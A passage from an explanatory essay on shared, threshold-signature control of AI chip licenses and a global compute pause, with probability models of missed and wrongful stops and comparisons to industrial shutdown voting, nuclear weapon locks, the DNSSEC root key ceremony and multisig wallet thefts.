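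The small-group exemption may also become less safe over time. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but the method weakens the assumption that slow connections prevent small groups of chips from working together as a large one. Aarne and Petrie themselves expect a baseline ruleset to be too difficult for early FlexHEG devices, so the first generation might lack the feature that makes shared control most tolerable.

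### Who would press a global pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to prevent training runs above an agreed size. In many cases, the hardware would count a run's operations and halt automatically when the run reached the cap, without anyone having to trigger it.

Whoever sets the cap would therefore decide most pauses in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the cap, because developers learn to build equally capable AI with less computing power. They also want regulators to be able to change it quickly. An international body, or a group of trusted governments, would set the limits, certify the hardware and oversee firmware updates.

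The proposal relies on licenses for a pause at short notice. Each chip would be licensed for a limited number of operations, and its owner would have to apply to a "central authority" for more. This authority could be a national regulator or a treaty body. It could approve renewals automatically in normal times, but refuse them if the chip had moved to a forbidden country, if its user was on a blacklist or if the current risk was too high.

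The proposal gives no voting rule for the central authority, and the rule would matter a great deal if the authority were a treaty body. The international precedents that Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss include the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. Both generally work by consensus. If renewals required consensus, any member could pause advanced AI everywhere, and if refusals required it, any member could prevent a pause. Automatic approval in normal times suggests that refusals would require consensus, which would make a pause very hard to trigger.

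A treaty body with a single key would also be a sole key holder, even if its members voted on licenses. The chips would check only the signature, so they would accept a license that the director had signed without a vote. A threshold signature would prevent this. Sastry and colleagues left both possibilities open when they suggested giving the start switch either to several parties or to a third party.

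### What nobody has designed yet

When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no one had built a prototype of multiparty control over training runs. Researchers had also proposed requiring several jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip, but this had no prototype or detailed design either. Petrie, whose circuit design is the most detailed, mentions approval by several independent entities only as a possible extension. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, does not cover sovereignty or the institutions that would do the enforcing.

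Choosing the signatories is a political problem, and the arguments for shared control favor different groups of countries. The need to get the switch built favors those that dominate the chip supply chain. The need for consent favors the much larger group whose companies and hospitals depend on the chips. A balance of power requires the main rivals, including China, whose participation Belfield considers unlikely. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations for their export controls, but China belongs only to the United Nations.

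Later changes to the list of key holders would be just as contentious. If all key holders must agree to admit a new one, each can keep its rivals out. A member may also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some governments have never recognized the withdrawal. In a licensing scheme, such a dispute would immediately affect the chips. If every member had to sign, the departing member's missing signature would stop every chip until somebody replaced its key. Under a 3-of-5 rule the chips would keep running, but two refusals among the four remaining members would then stop them.

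Ansari also leaves open the hard question of what to do when a signatory does not respond. If silence counted as consent after a deadline, a chip's owner could discard a government's refusal and claim that the government had never answered.

Governments could issue longer licenses, appoint substitutes who may sign for an absent member, or rely on a fallback and on extensions approved by a majority. Each of these remedies has a drawback. For example, appointing a substitute creates another key that a thief could steal.

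Managing the keys would be a large job because each government would need its own signing service and its own list of approved chips. The lists would sometimes differ because of errors, delays or real disagreements, and the members would have to find out which before the licenses ran out. A start switch would involve much less traffic, but Ansari notes that collecting several approvals could delay the beginning of a training run, and nobody has worked out by how much.

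Governments could begin answering these questions with existing chips. Five agencies could practice issuing joint licenses for a few hundred ordinary servers while one refuses to sign, another loses its key and a third stops responding without warning.

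## How the signature rule changes the odds of failure and abuse

In a drill like that, the damage done by one silent agency would depend on how many signatures a license needs. A simple probability model gives a rough idea of how much. It takes three numbers for each key holder:

- In a real danger, when nobody ought to renew the licenses, the holder signs anyway with a probability of 0.20.
- In normal times, the holder wrongly refuses or fails to answer with a probability of 0.05.
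- A thief has a copy of the holder's key with a probability of 0.02.

These probabilities are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The model also assumes that the holders are independent, so one holder's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Governments that share intelligence or software would often err together, which would weaken much of the protection the figures suggest.

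### Working out the odds

If each of n holders makes a certain mistake with probability p, the chance that at least m of them make it is

P(at least m) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = m, m + 1, … n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. In words: for each number of mistaken holders that is large enough to cause the failure, multiply the number of possible groups of that size by the probability that exactly that group errs, and add up the results. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same formula to study how committees approve good and bad projects.

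Suppose AI chips keep running only if at least t of n key holders sign. A necessary stop is missed only if at least t holders sign despite the danger. A wrongful stop requires a blocking group of at least n − t + 1 holders who refuse to sign or don't respond. To run the chips without authorization, an attacker would have to steal t keys.

For missed stops under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that a particular three holders sign and the other two refuse is 0.2³ × 0.8², or 0.00512. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so exactly three sign 5.12 percent of the time. Exactly four sign 0.64 percent of the time and all five 0.03 percent, for a total of 5.8 percent.

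| Rule | Missed stop | Wrongful stop | Unauthorized running |
|---|---|---|---|
| License, one holder | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| License, 2-of-3 | 10.4% | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| License, 3-of-3 | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| License, 1-of-5 | 67% | 0.00003% | 9.6% |
| License, 2-of-5 | 26% | 0.003% | 0.38% |
| License, 3-of-5 | 5.8% | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| License, 4-of-5 | 0.67% | 2.3% | 0.00008% |
| License, 5-of-5 | 0.03% | 22.6% | below 0.000001% |
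| Stop command, 5-of-5 | 67% | at most 0.00003% | not applicable |

A single holder does worse than a 3-of-5 rule in every column. Requiring three holders to all sign is not clearly better than having one. Missed stops fall from 20 percent to under 1 percent, but one renewal in seven fails for no good reason, because any of the three holders can cause the failure.

The rule that Aarne and Petrie suggest to limit abuse, under which a license from any one major state is enough, almost eliminates wrongful stops. But in a real danger, the chips stop only if all five holders recognize it and refuse a license, and 67 percent of the time at least one doesn't. A stop command that needs all five signatures fails just as often, since a single unconvinced holder can block it.

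### A lost key among cryptographers

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used a 3-of-3 rule in its 2025 annual election. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes, and all three parts were required to prevent any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes. One trustee irretrievably lost their part, so the votes could not be decrypted. In a notice of November 21, IACR (2025) called the loss an honest human mistake, voided the election and announced a new one with a 2-of-3 rule.

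In the model, the same change for chip licenses cuts wrongful stops from 14.3 percent to 0.73 percent, but it raises missed stops from 0.8 percent to 10.4 percent and makes unauthorized running about 150 times as likely. The association could rerun an election, and it evidently decided that a lost key was a bigger worry than two dishonest trustees. Key holders for AI chips might choose differently.

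### Thieves, silence and larger groups

The table treats theft and bad judgment separately, but an owner who ought to be stopped could benefit from both. Stealing enough keys outright is hard, but with one stolen key under a 3-of-5 rule, the owner needs only two more signatures. If the owner can use a key when its holder wrongly signs or a thief has a copy, the probability that each key is available rises from 20 to 21.6 percent, and the chance of getting three signatures rises from 5.8 to 7.1 percent. The very low odds in the last column are therefore slightly misleading.

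The 5 percent chance of a wrongful refusal also combines deliberate refusals with cases where a holder is unreachable. Suppose that a holder deliberately refuses without good cause 1 percent of the time and is unreachable 4 percent of the time. A 4-of-5 license rule and a 2-of-5 stop command differ only in how they treat silence, which counts toward a stop under the license rule but not under the stop command. Under the license rule, the chance of a wrongful stop is 2.3 percent and the chance of a missed stop is 0.67 percent. Under the stop command, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance of a missed stop doubles to 1.3 percent, even if the command always reaches the chips. A thief with two keys could also use the stop command to shut down the chips, and the chance of two keys being stolen is 0.38 percent.

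Adding holders can reduce the odds of both missed and wrongful stops. Under Congressman Foster's suggestion that any four of six countries could issue a license, the odds are 1.7 percent for a missed stop and 0.22 percent for a wrongful one. Requiring six of nine regulators, which fits the two-thirds fraction Petrie suggested, gives 0.31 percent and 0.06 percent, both lower than with 3-of-5.

Taken literally, the model implies that there should be hundreds of holders. Sah and Stiglitz made the same point about committees, noting that if evaluations cost nothing, an organization could easily reach perfect decisions by adding evaluators. But each additional government would need a signing service, a secure key and enough technical staff to judge whether a danger was real. It would also have to be about as competent as the others, because a holder who signs every request contributes no judgment.

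### Voting in emergency shutdown systems

Refineries and chemical plants have a similar problem with sensors. An automatic safety system might close a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. It can fail to act in an emergency, or it can act when there isn't one, which engineers call a spurious trip. These systems typically keep a circuit energized while the plant runs, so that a broken wire causes a shutdown, as releasing a dead man's switch would.

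Engineers count the sensors that must vote to shut the plant down, whereas a license rule counts the signatures that keep chips running. "One out of two" therefore means that either of two sensors can stop the plant, which corresponds to a license rule of 2-of-2. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), from a safety consultancy, works through four arrangements. It gives no unit for its rates of false shutdowns, and the times in the last column assume that they are per hour:

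| Sensors that must vote to stop | Equivalent license rule | Chance of failing in an emergency | Average time between false shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 1-of-1 | 3.3% | 25 years |
| One out of two | 2-of-2 | 0.14% | 13 years |
| Two out of two | 1-of-2 | 6.6% | 39,000 years |
| Two out of three | 2-of-3 | 0.43% | 13,000 years |

A second sensor reduces one kind of failure and doubles the other. If either sensor can stop the plant, the system rarely fails in an emergency, but it has twice as many parts that can cause a false shutdown. If both have to agree, false shutdowns almost vanish and failures in an emergency double. With three sensors and a vote of two, both are much rarer than with one sensor. Kenexis describes this arrangement as the most complex and costly of the four but very popular where a plant needs high safety and can't tolerate many false shutdowns. (The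 times of 13,000 and 39,000 years are so long because the calculation, like the model of key holders, leaves out shared causes of failure.)

*Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, compares such rules by counting how many faulty devices each can tolerate. For licenses, a t-of-n rule, which requires t of n holders to sign, tolerates t − 1 holders who wrongly sign and n − t who wrongly refuse. A 2-of-3 rule uses the smallest group that can tolerate one of each. A 3-of-5 rule tolerates two of each, and a 5-of-5 rule tolerates four wrongful signatures but no wrongful refusals.

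The conversion between the two counts is easy to get wrong. If M of N sensors must vote to stop a plant, avoiding a false shutdown requires N − M + 1 of them to work correctly. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, found that an industry technical report had overlooked this in its formula for two-out-of-four voting. The oil company Saudi Aramco had taken its formulas from that report. Diplomats drafting a treaty on chip licenses could make the same mistake, and an engineer would be less likely to notice it.

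Engineers also avoid false shutdowns for safety reasons. According to Ye, operators who see too many of them lose trust in the system and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Staff also have to investigate each false shutdown and restart the plant, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. Similarly, if a badly run license scheme caused a few groundless shutdowns, governments might respond by issuing very long licenses or telling their officials to sign everything. Wrongful stops would then lead to missed stops, although the model treats the two as separate.

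The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false shutdowns for each safety function. Governments could similarly agree on limits for missed and wrongful stops before arguing about seats and vetoes. For instance, if they wanted missed stops below 2 percent and wrongful stops below 0.25 percent, no rule with five of the model's key holders would meet both limits, but a 4-of-6 rule would.

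The analogy is weak for false shutdowns, which engineers usually count as "safe failures" because they assume a stopped plant is harmless. That isn't always true even in their field. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that goes off while somebody is driving. Stopping the chips that run a hospital's systems could also be dangerous.

### Failures that stay hidden

Kenexis also distinguishes failures that are obvious when they happen from failures that stay hidden until an emergency. A broken wire in the shutdown circuit stops the plant immediately, so somebody repairs it, but a jammed valve goes unnoticed until it has to close.

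A lost license key is like the broken wire, because the holder's signature will be missing at the next renewal. A lost key for a stop command is like the jammed valve, because nobody asks for that signature in normal times and the loss might not be noticed until an emergency. Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing, and more frequent tests find them sooner. If a holder had a 10 percent chance of losing its key in any year, yearly tests would leave an average chance of about 5 percent that the key was already missing when a stop became necessary. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.4 percent.

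Licenses have their own hidden failure, which is that a holder who signs automatically can look reliable for years. Only a real danger or a convincing exercise reveals whether the holder's officials can refuse to sign. Testing whether the signing service responds would not reveal this.

### Deciding which mistake is worse

The choice between the remaining rules depends on how harmful a missed stop is compared with a wrongful one, and on how often the danger is real.

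Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 changes the outcome only when exactly three holders sign, which happens in 2.1 percent of normal renewals and 5.1 percent of renewals during a danger. Suppose the holders renew licenses weekly and one renewal in a thousand, or about one every 19 years, falls in a real danger. Over a thousand renewals, the stricter rule causes about 21 more wrongful stops and prevents 0.05 missed stops. It is worth adopting only if a missed stop does more than about 420 times as much harm as a wrongful stop.

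The same comparison for each step gives the best rule for five holders:

| Harm of a missed stop, relative to a wrongful stop | Best license rule |
|---|---|
| 0.07 to 5.5 times | 2-of-5 |
| 5.5 to 420 times | 3-of-5 |
| 420 to 32,000 times | 4-of-5 |
| More than 32,000 times | 5-of-5 |

If a worldwide wrongful stop cost $1 billion and a missed stop $100 billion, 3-of-5 would be the best rule. If a missed stop cost $1 trillion instead, 4-of-5 would be best. People who think a missed stop could lead to human extinction will probably consider it more than 32,000 times as harmful as a wrongful stop, and so favor unanimity. Much of the disagreement about thresholds may therefore be about how harmful a missed stop would be. But 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 are each best over a range of ratios between the two harms that spans a factor of about 76, so two governments can differ a good deal about the harms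 and still want the same rule.

Smuggling is a smaller but more common danger. If one renewal request in ten came from a smuggler, and licensing a smuggler did as much harm as cutting off an honest owner, 3-of-5 would again be best. The holders would need to consider licensing a smuggler almost four times as harmful as cutting off an honest owner before 4-of-5 became the better choice.

Sah and Stiglitz showed that majority rule is optimal when the two kinds of individual error are equally likely and the two risks, weighted by frequency and harm, are also equal. In other cases, a different threshold can do better. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested a version of this idea on committees of language models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected items such as computer programs and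 solutions to math problems. Choosing the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error was, instead of always using a majority, reduced the average loss by about 13 percent on items not used to choose the threshold. The result may not carry over to governments, but it supports setting the threshold according to the stakes instead of defaulting to a majority.

The results also depend heavily on how reliable the holders are. If each holder wrongly refuses or fails to answer 5 percent of the time, and renewals are weekly, a 5-of-5 rule would stop the chips by mistake about once a month, which no one would tolerate, while a 3-of-5 rule would do so about once in 17 years. If the failure rate were only 0.1 percent, 5-of-5 would cause a wrongful stop about once in four years. It would then be the best rule once a missed stop was around 780 times as harmful as a wrongful one, compared with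 32,000 times at the 5 percent rate. A group that wants unanimity should therefore spend a lot on backup staff and equipment, although these would not help against a government that refuses on purpose.

### Holders who adjust to the rule

In the model, a key holder's error rates are the same under every rule, but people vote differently when the rule changes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, as *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) recounts.

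Under unanimity, a juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if everybody else votes to convict. A juror who thinks this through may conclude that the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and vote with them despite doubts. A key holder under a 5-of-5 license rule is in a similar position. Its refusal matters only if the other four have signed, and it may reason that if four competent governments see no danger, perhaps there isn't one. It might also sign to avoid a quarrel, trusting somebody else to refuse.

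Holders would have to be much more willing to sign under a unanimity rule for it to miss as few necessary stops as a lower threshold. If each holder has a 20 percent chance of signing in a real danger under 3-of-5, that chance would have to rise to 57 percent under 5-of-5 for the two rules to miss equally many stops. Matching 4-of-5 would require a rise to 37 percent. Talking to one another before signing might help, because holders could then learn what the others know instead of guessing it from their votes.

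### How long a license should last

A longer license reduces wrongful stops because it gives a silent holder more time to come back. If half of ongoing outages end each day, fewer than 1 percent last longer than seven days. If chips always have seven days of computing in reserve, the chance that a holder is silent for too long therefore falls from 4 percent to about 0.03 percent. Wrongful stops under a 5-of-5 rule fall from 22.6 to 5.1 percent, and nearly all of those that remain come from deliberate refusals, which a reserve cannot fix.

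This benefit comes from Petrie's licenses lasting for days, which also makes a stop slower. But the size of each license and the size of the reserve can be chosen separately, because in Petrie's circuit design a new license adds to whatever allowance is left.

Suppose a chip runs constantly and its owner gets a new seven-day license whenever 3.5 days remain. Its allowance then moves between 3.5 and 10.5 days, so the chip is guaranteed to keep running through an outage of up to 3.5 days, but stopping it could take up to 10.5. If the owner instead keeps six days in reserve and adds one day at a time, the allowance stays between six and seven days. The chip can then run through a six-day outage, and stopping it takes at most seven days. Small licenses on top of a fixed reserve are therefore better in both respects, but the key holders have to sign more often and track how much each chip has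 left.

A reserve doesn't always help, because in the circuit design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If a data center had a power cut while the signing service was down, its chips would not restart, even if they had six days of allowance left before the cut. The firmware design also loses the unused part of the current license, but it could keep further licenses in storage and load one of those. Stored licenses would also delay a shutdown. A regulator that handed out four weekly licenses at once would have to wait up to four weeks for the chips to stop.

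Hardware may also limit how short a license can be. In the firmware design, the safest way to prevent an owner from reusing licenses is to record each one permanently in tiny fuses on the chip, and Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life could get a new license only every 18 days, so the key holders could not choose weekly licenses. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request fresh authorization each time, which avoids the limit but makes the system more complicated.

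The circuit design has a similar issue in one of its backup blocks, which uses no cryptography and only checks that a license contains the right parts of a long secret. Each license reveals some of the secret, so Petrie assumes monthly licenses here instead of daily ones. The ordinary blocks would still stop the chip first, but if an attacker had defeated them, the backup might take a month to do so.

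### An emergency measured in hours

Week-long licenses are of little use against a danger that will be over or out of control within hours. If their expiry dates are spread evenly through the week, only 3.6 percent of chips stop within six hours of the last renewal, and with a six-day reserve none do. The signature rule hardly matters in such an emergency, because nearly all the chips keep running even under a 5-of-5 rule, which makes it almost certain that the holders will refuse to renew.

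With 12-hour licenses (Petrie assumes two a day in one calculation), withholding renewals would stop half of the chips within six hours. One-hour licenses would stop them all within an hour, but so would any accidental interruption that lasted longer than that. That risk might be acceptable for a cluster that trains new models, since its owner can save the work regularly and resume later, but it would be reckless for chips that support a hospital. Licenses could therefore be short for training and long for essential services.

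The rules on a FlexHEG device would change even more slowly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only about a month, so that corrections reach every device quickly, and that later versions could last longer unless AI began to develop too fast for the rules to keep up. Even with a one-month limit, a device could run for weeks under rules that the governments had already replaced.

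In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it particularly plausible that a country could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking an agreement. AI has become far more capable since then, so that judgment needs regular review. They argued that if this became possible, agreements that depend on detecting a violation and then retaliating would be unstable and dangerous, because the response would come too late. Rules already in the chip would be safer, since they can block a forbidden computation before it begins. Refusing to renew licenses also comes after the violation. If the danger unfolded within hours, key holders would need to have withheld permission for the training run at the start, or to rely on someone at the data center who could cut the power.

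## Whether key holders would act independently

A 3-of-5 rule looks safe in the model because several unlikely mistakes have to coincide. Designers of nuclear weapons rely on the same arithmetic. Two switches, called stronglinks, keep stray electricity out of a US warhead's firing system. If each fails in one accident in a thousand, both fail in one in a million, the most that US safety rules allow. But if one failure in a hundred also disabled the other switch, both would fail in about one accident in 100,000, ten times the limit. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the two switches typically respond to different signals, so that a flaw in one should leave the other working.

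Governments are much harder to separate than switches.

### How holders could fail together

Allied governments often make the same decision because one depends on another. Belfield's chip agreement needs five countries, and four of them (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) rely on the United States for much of their defense. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment after American officials pressed them to. Any of the four might refuse to help Washington cut off a customer, but the customer could not safely assume that they would decide independently. The two departments that held the Clipper chip's keys were a more extreme case, since both answered to the same president.

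A state can coerce key holders into acting together even without an alliance. To stop someone's chips under a 3-of-5 rule, it would need three key holders to refuse, and it could threaten all three governments with the same tariff.

Holders with no political ties might still share a supplier. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends that license authorizers keep their keys in certified hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. This is sound advice for each holder separately. But if five governments each buy the device with the best certificate, they may all buy the same one, and a single flaw could then expose or disable every key. Signing software copied from one another would carry the same risk.

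They might also believe the same false report. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British intelligence both used claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories from an informant codenamed Curveball. German intelligence had passed the claims on, and they were false. If five governments refused licenses on the word of one such informant, their five refusals would rest on no more evidence than one. (Shared information does not always lead to a shared decision, though. Germany opposed the invasion.)

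Finally, holders may give up their independence for convenience. A government without a good signing service might lend its key to a partner, or sign a year's licenses at once. Only the firmware version of Petrie's two designs allows signing in advance, but neither design can detect that someone else holds a key.

### Adding shared failures to the calculation

Suppose that in a fraction c of cases all five holders act as one, for any of these reasons, and that otherwise they decide separately. When they act as one, they fail as often as a single holder would:

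P(failure) = c × P(one holder fails) + (1 − c) × P(independent holders fail)

If one key holder would cause a wrongful stop in 5 percent of cases, five independent holders under a 3-of-5 rule would cause one in 0.12 percent. If the five act as one in 20 percent of cases and independently in the rest, the chance rises to about 1.1 percent (0.2 × 5 percent + 0.8 × 0.12 percent), or nine times the independent figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the cases in which they act together.

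Unauthorized running increases most, roughly fiftyfold, from 0.008 to about 0.4 percent, if a thief who gets one key gets them all 20 percent of the time. Missed stops increase less, from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

Adding holders does not remove the shared part. Even with a thousand of them and a majority rule, wrongful stops could not fall below 1 percent, which is 0.2 × 5 percent. Adding allies can do even less:

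| Key holders | Rule | Wrongful stop | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1-of-1 | 5% | 20% |
| Five, always independent | 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| Five, acting as one in 20% of cases | 3-of-5 | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| Nine, acting as one in 20% of cases | 6-of-9 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Three allies who always agree, two independent | 3-of-5 | 5% | 20% |
| Five allies who always agree, two independent | 4-of-7 | 5% | 20% |
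| Three allies who always agree, four independent | 4-of-7 | 0.9% | 12% |

Three allies who always agree can issue or block any license under a 3-of-5 rule, so the other two holders have no influence and the group performs exactly like one holder. Adding two more allies and moving to a 4-of-7 rule doesn't change this. If the two new holders are independent instead, the three allies can issue or block a license only if at least one of the four other holders agrees, and wrongful stops fall from 5 to 0.9 percent.

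A stricter threshold does not fix shared failures either, because moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 changes nothing when all five key holders act as one. The stricter rule therefore causes a fifth fewer additional wrongful stops and prevents a fifth fewer missed stops than it would with independent holders, so the ratio of harms that would justify it stays at about 420.

The 20 percent rate is invented, like the model's other numbers, and holding it constant is probably too optimistic. Allies are likely to vote together most often in a war or a trade dispute, which is when a foreign customer would most need one of them to dissent.

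### Nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. Sastry and colleagues cite PALs as a precedent for their start switch because several authorized people have to take part in unlocking a weapon. Engineers designed some early combination locks so that two people could each know half the code. But all these people carry out one person's decision. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, explains that the president is the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons and that nobody else has a formal veto. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes authority, the legal right to give an order, from the ability to carry it out. American practice divides only the ability, but shared control of chips would also have to divide the authority.

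The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Screening includes a background investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and evaluation continues after people start the job. The rule is a good defense against one disloyal or unstable person, but it helps much less against a mistaken order, because both people work under the same command. Key holders for chips would also need competence. A government without its own experts could hold a key, but it could not tell whether its partners were right to refuse a license.

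Dual-key arrangements come closest to control by two governments. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed its warhead, so neither country could use the weapon alone.

Elsewhere in NATO, joint control was much weaker in practice. Around 1960, American inspectors found aircraft in Germany and Turkey carrying usable American nuclear weapons, with local pilots in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

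PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, were meant to solve this problem, but the military was slow to install them. When Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, fought in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the unlock code in its American silos to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the people who had to use the lock had made it useless for convenience.

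A locked nuclear weapon and an unlicensed chip both do nothing until someone supplies a valid code. But an absent code holder causes no trouble on an ordinary day for a weapon meant to sit unused for decades, while a chip can keep running only if the key holders keep renewing its license. The nuclear record is therefore useful for learning how to restrain a rogue individual, but it offers little guidance on how several governments could keep signing renewals week after week.

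### The internet's root key

The internet's root key is a closer comparison because its signatures expire. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures that let a computer check that the answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in two secure facilities in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside key holders meet at one of them to sign material for the next three months.

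Each facility has seven outside holders, and at least three normally have to attend. Seven more people hold shares for recovering the key after a disaster. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, reports in *Trusted Community Representatives* that these 21 people come from 17 countries. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, which signs the root's contents every day, may serve.

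Kolkman (2015) reports in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* that the ceremony's specification assumes 5 percent of participants are dishonest and requires the chance of a successful conspiracy to be below one in a million. If a conspiracy needed five particular people, the chance that all five were dishonest would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. That calculation assumes that each person becomes dishonest independently, but staff who share an employer could all receive the same improper instruction.

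Kolkman, who held one of the keys, adds that in an emergency ICANN's staff could drill open the holders' deposit boxes and use the key without them. The outside holders therefore serve mainly as auditors. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), another holder describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags to see whether anyone had opened them.

A proposal in the archives of ICANN (2008) would have divided the key among the 12 organizations that already ran the internet's root servers, because any single organization might fail or come under someone's control. The system in use instead has individuals as the outside holders, and one organization runs both facilities.

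*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that for ten years the staff solved every problem on the day of the ceremony, but then two serious problems arose within three months. In February 2020, a safe would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days while the organizers worried that the outside key holders would have to fly home. The broken lock delayed the ceremony by four days, and having more keys would not have prevented this.

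The pandemic was a bigger test. In April, four of the seven holders sent their credentials to surrogates in Los Angeles who all worked for ICANN, which gave ICANN's staff more than the three credentials a ceremony needed. ICANN's board had also considered suspending the signatures, but Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that the board saw a risk of widespread outages. The holders were spread around the world to prevent collusion, but Davies calls that distance "your worst enemy" when recovering from a threat like this one.

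The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, so they would not need to meet again that year. In December, Pavez (2020), who managed the key for ICANN, announced a similar ceremony for February 2021, again with nine months of signatures. The two emergency ceremonies together covered a year and a half.

There is no sign that anyone misused the key. The holders followed the April ceremony by video and could interrupt, and ICANN streamed it to the public. For chips, though, the same workaround could defeat the purpose of the switch, because a key holder's refusal would take effect only after the nine months of licenses ran out.

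ICANN has also had trouble with a common supplier. In April 2023 it learned that the maker of its hardware security modules was leaving the business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that no other viable device had the highest security certification, and that ICANN's modules could not transfer a private key to another maker's product. Verisign, which has separate duties and a separate key, used the same supplier and had the same problem, according to Mitchell's *Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* (2023).

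ICANN had just generated a new root key on the old devices, and Mitchell warned that it would probably have to abandon that key and make another. The key made in its place, KSK-2024, took over on October 11, 2026, three and a half years after the bad news. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, the change went as planned, though some systems reportedly had trouble. ICANN could replace its key, which would be impossible with a key fixed in a chip's wiring.

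### Thefts from shared wallets

Some cryptocurrency wallets release money only when enough key holders sign. Several of the largest thefts have been from such wallets:

| Theft | Signatures needed | Who really controlled them | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company could use five keys | $620 million |
| WazirX, July 2024 | 4 of 6 | Two companies | $230 million |
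| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 | One company, using one outside provider's software | $1.5 billion |

Ronin, a network that served an online game, had nine key holders, but Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them. In November 2021 a fifth holder let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and thieves used it three months later to rob the network. Sky Mavis took six days to notice. In the model, a thief obtains five keys from nine independent holders about once in 2.7 million tries. When one company can use all five, the thief only has to breach that company, and the chance of that is 2 percent.

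WazirX, an Indian exchange, held five keys, and a separate custody company, Liminal, held the sixth. A transfer normally needed three signatures from WazirX and one from Liminal. Thieves got all four, and the two companies then blamed each other. At Bybit, another exchange, three people had to approve the transfer that thieves exploited, but all three relied on the same provider's software to see what they were approving. Bybit lost more than twice as much as Ronin, even though nobody had lent a key.

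These cases show that the number of signatures required can be a poor guide to how many people or systems a thief has to defeat. They cannot show how often shared control fails, because only thefts make the news. They also all involve unauthorized use, so they are not evidence of whether governments would refuse together.

### When partial independence is enough

Five holders could still do better than one, even if they often acted together. If they acted as one in half of all cases, the model gives wrongful stops of 2.6 percent under a 3-of-5 rule, compared with 5 percent for a single holder, and missed stops of 13 percent, compared with 20 percent. If they acted as one in 20 percent of cases, as originally assumed, those shared decisions would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time before the group caused as many wrongful stops as one holder.

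If each key holder checked less carefully because it trusted the others to check, five governments sharing the switch might be worse than one that knows it alone will get the blame. Customers might also accept a switch because it is labelled "shared control" when one government effectively controls it, and they would find out only when it was used against them.

But holders can be useful even when they cannot prevent anything. In 2020 the root key's outside holders no longer held their credentials, yet they could still watch and object. An allied government that held a key and knew why Washington had cut off a customer could at least say publicly if the stated reason was false.

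### Making holders more independent

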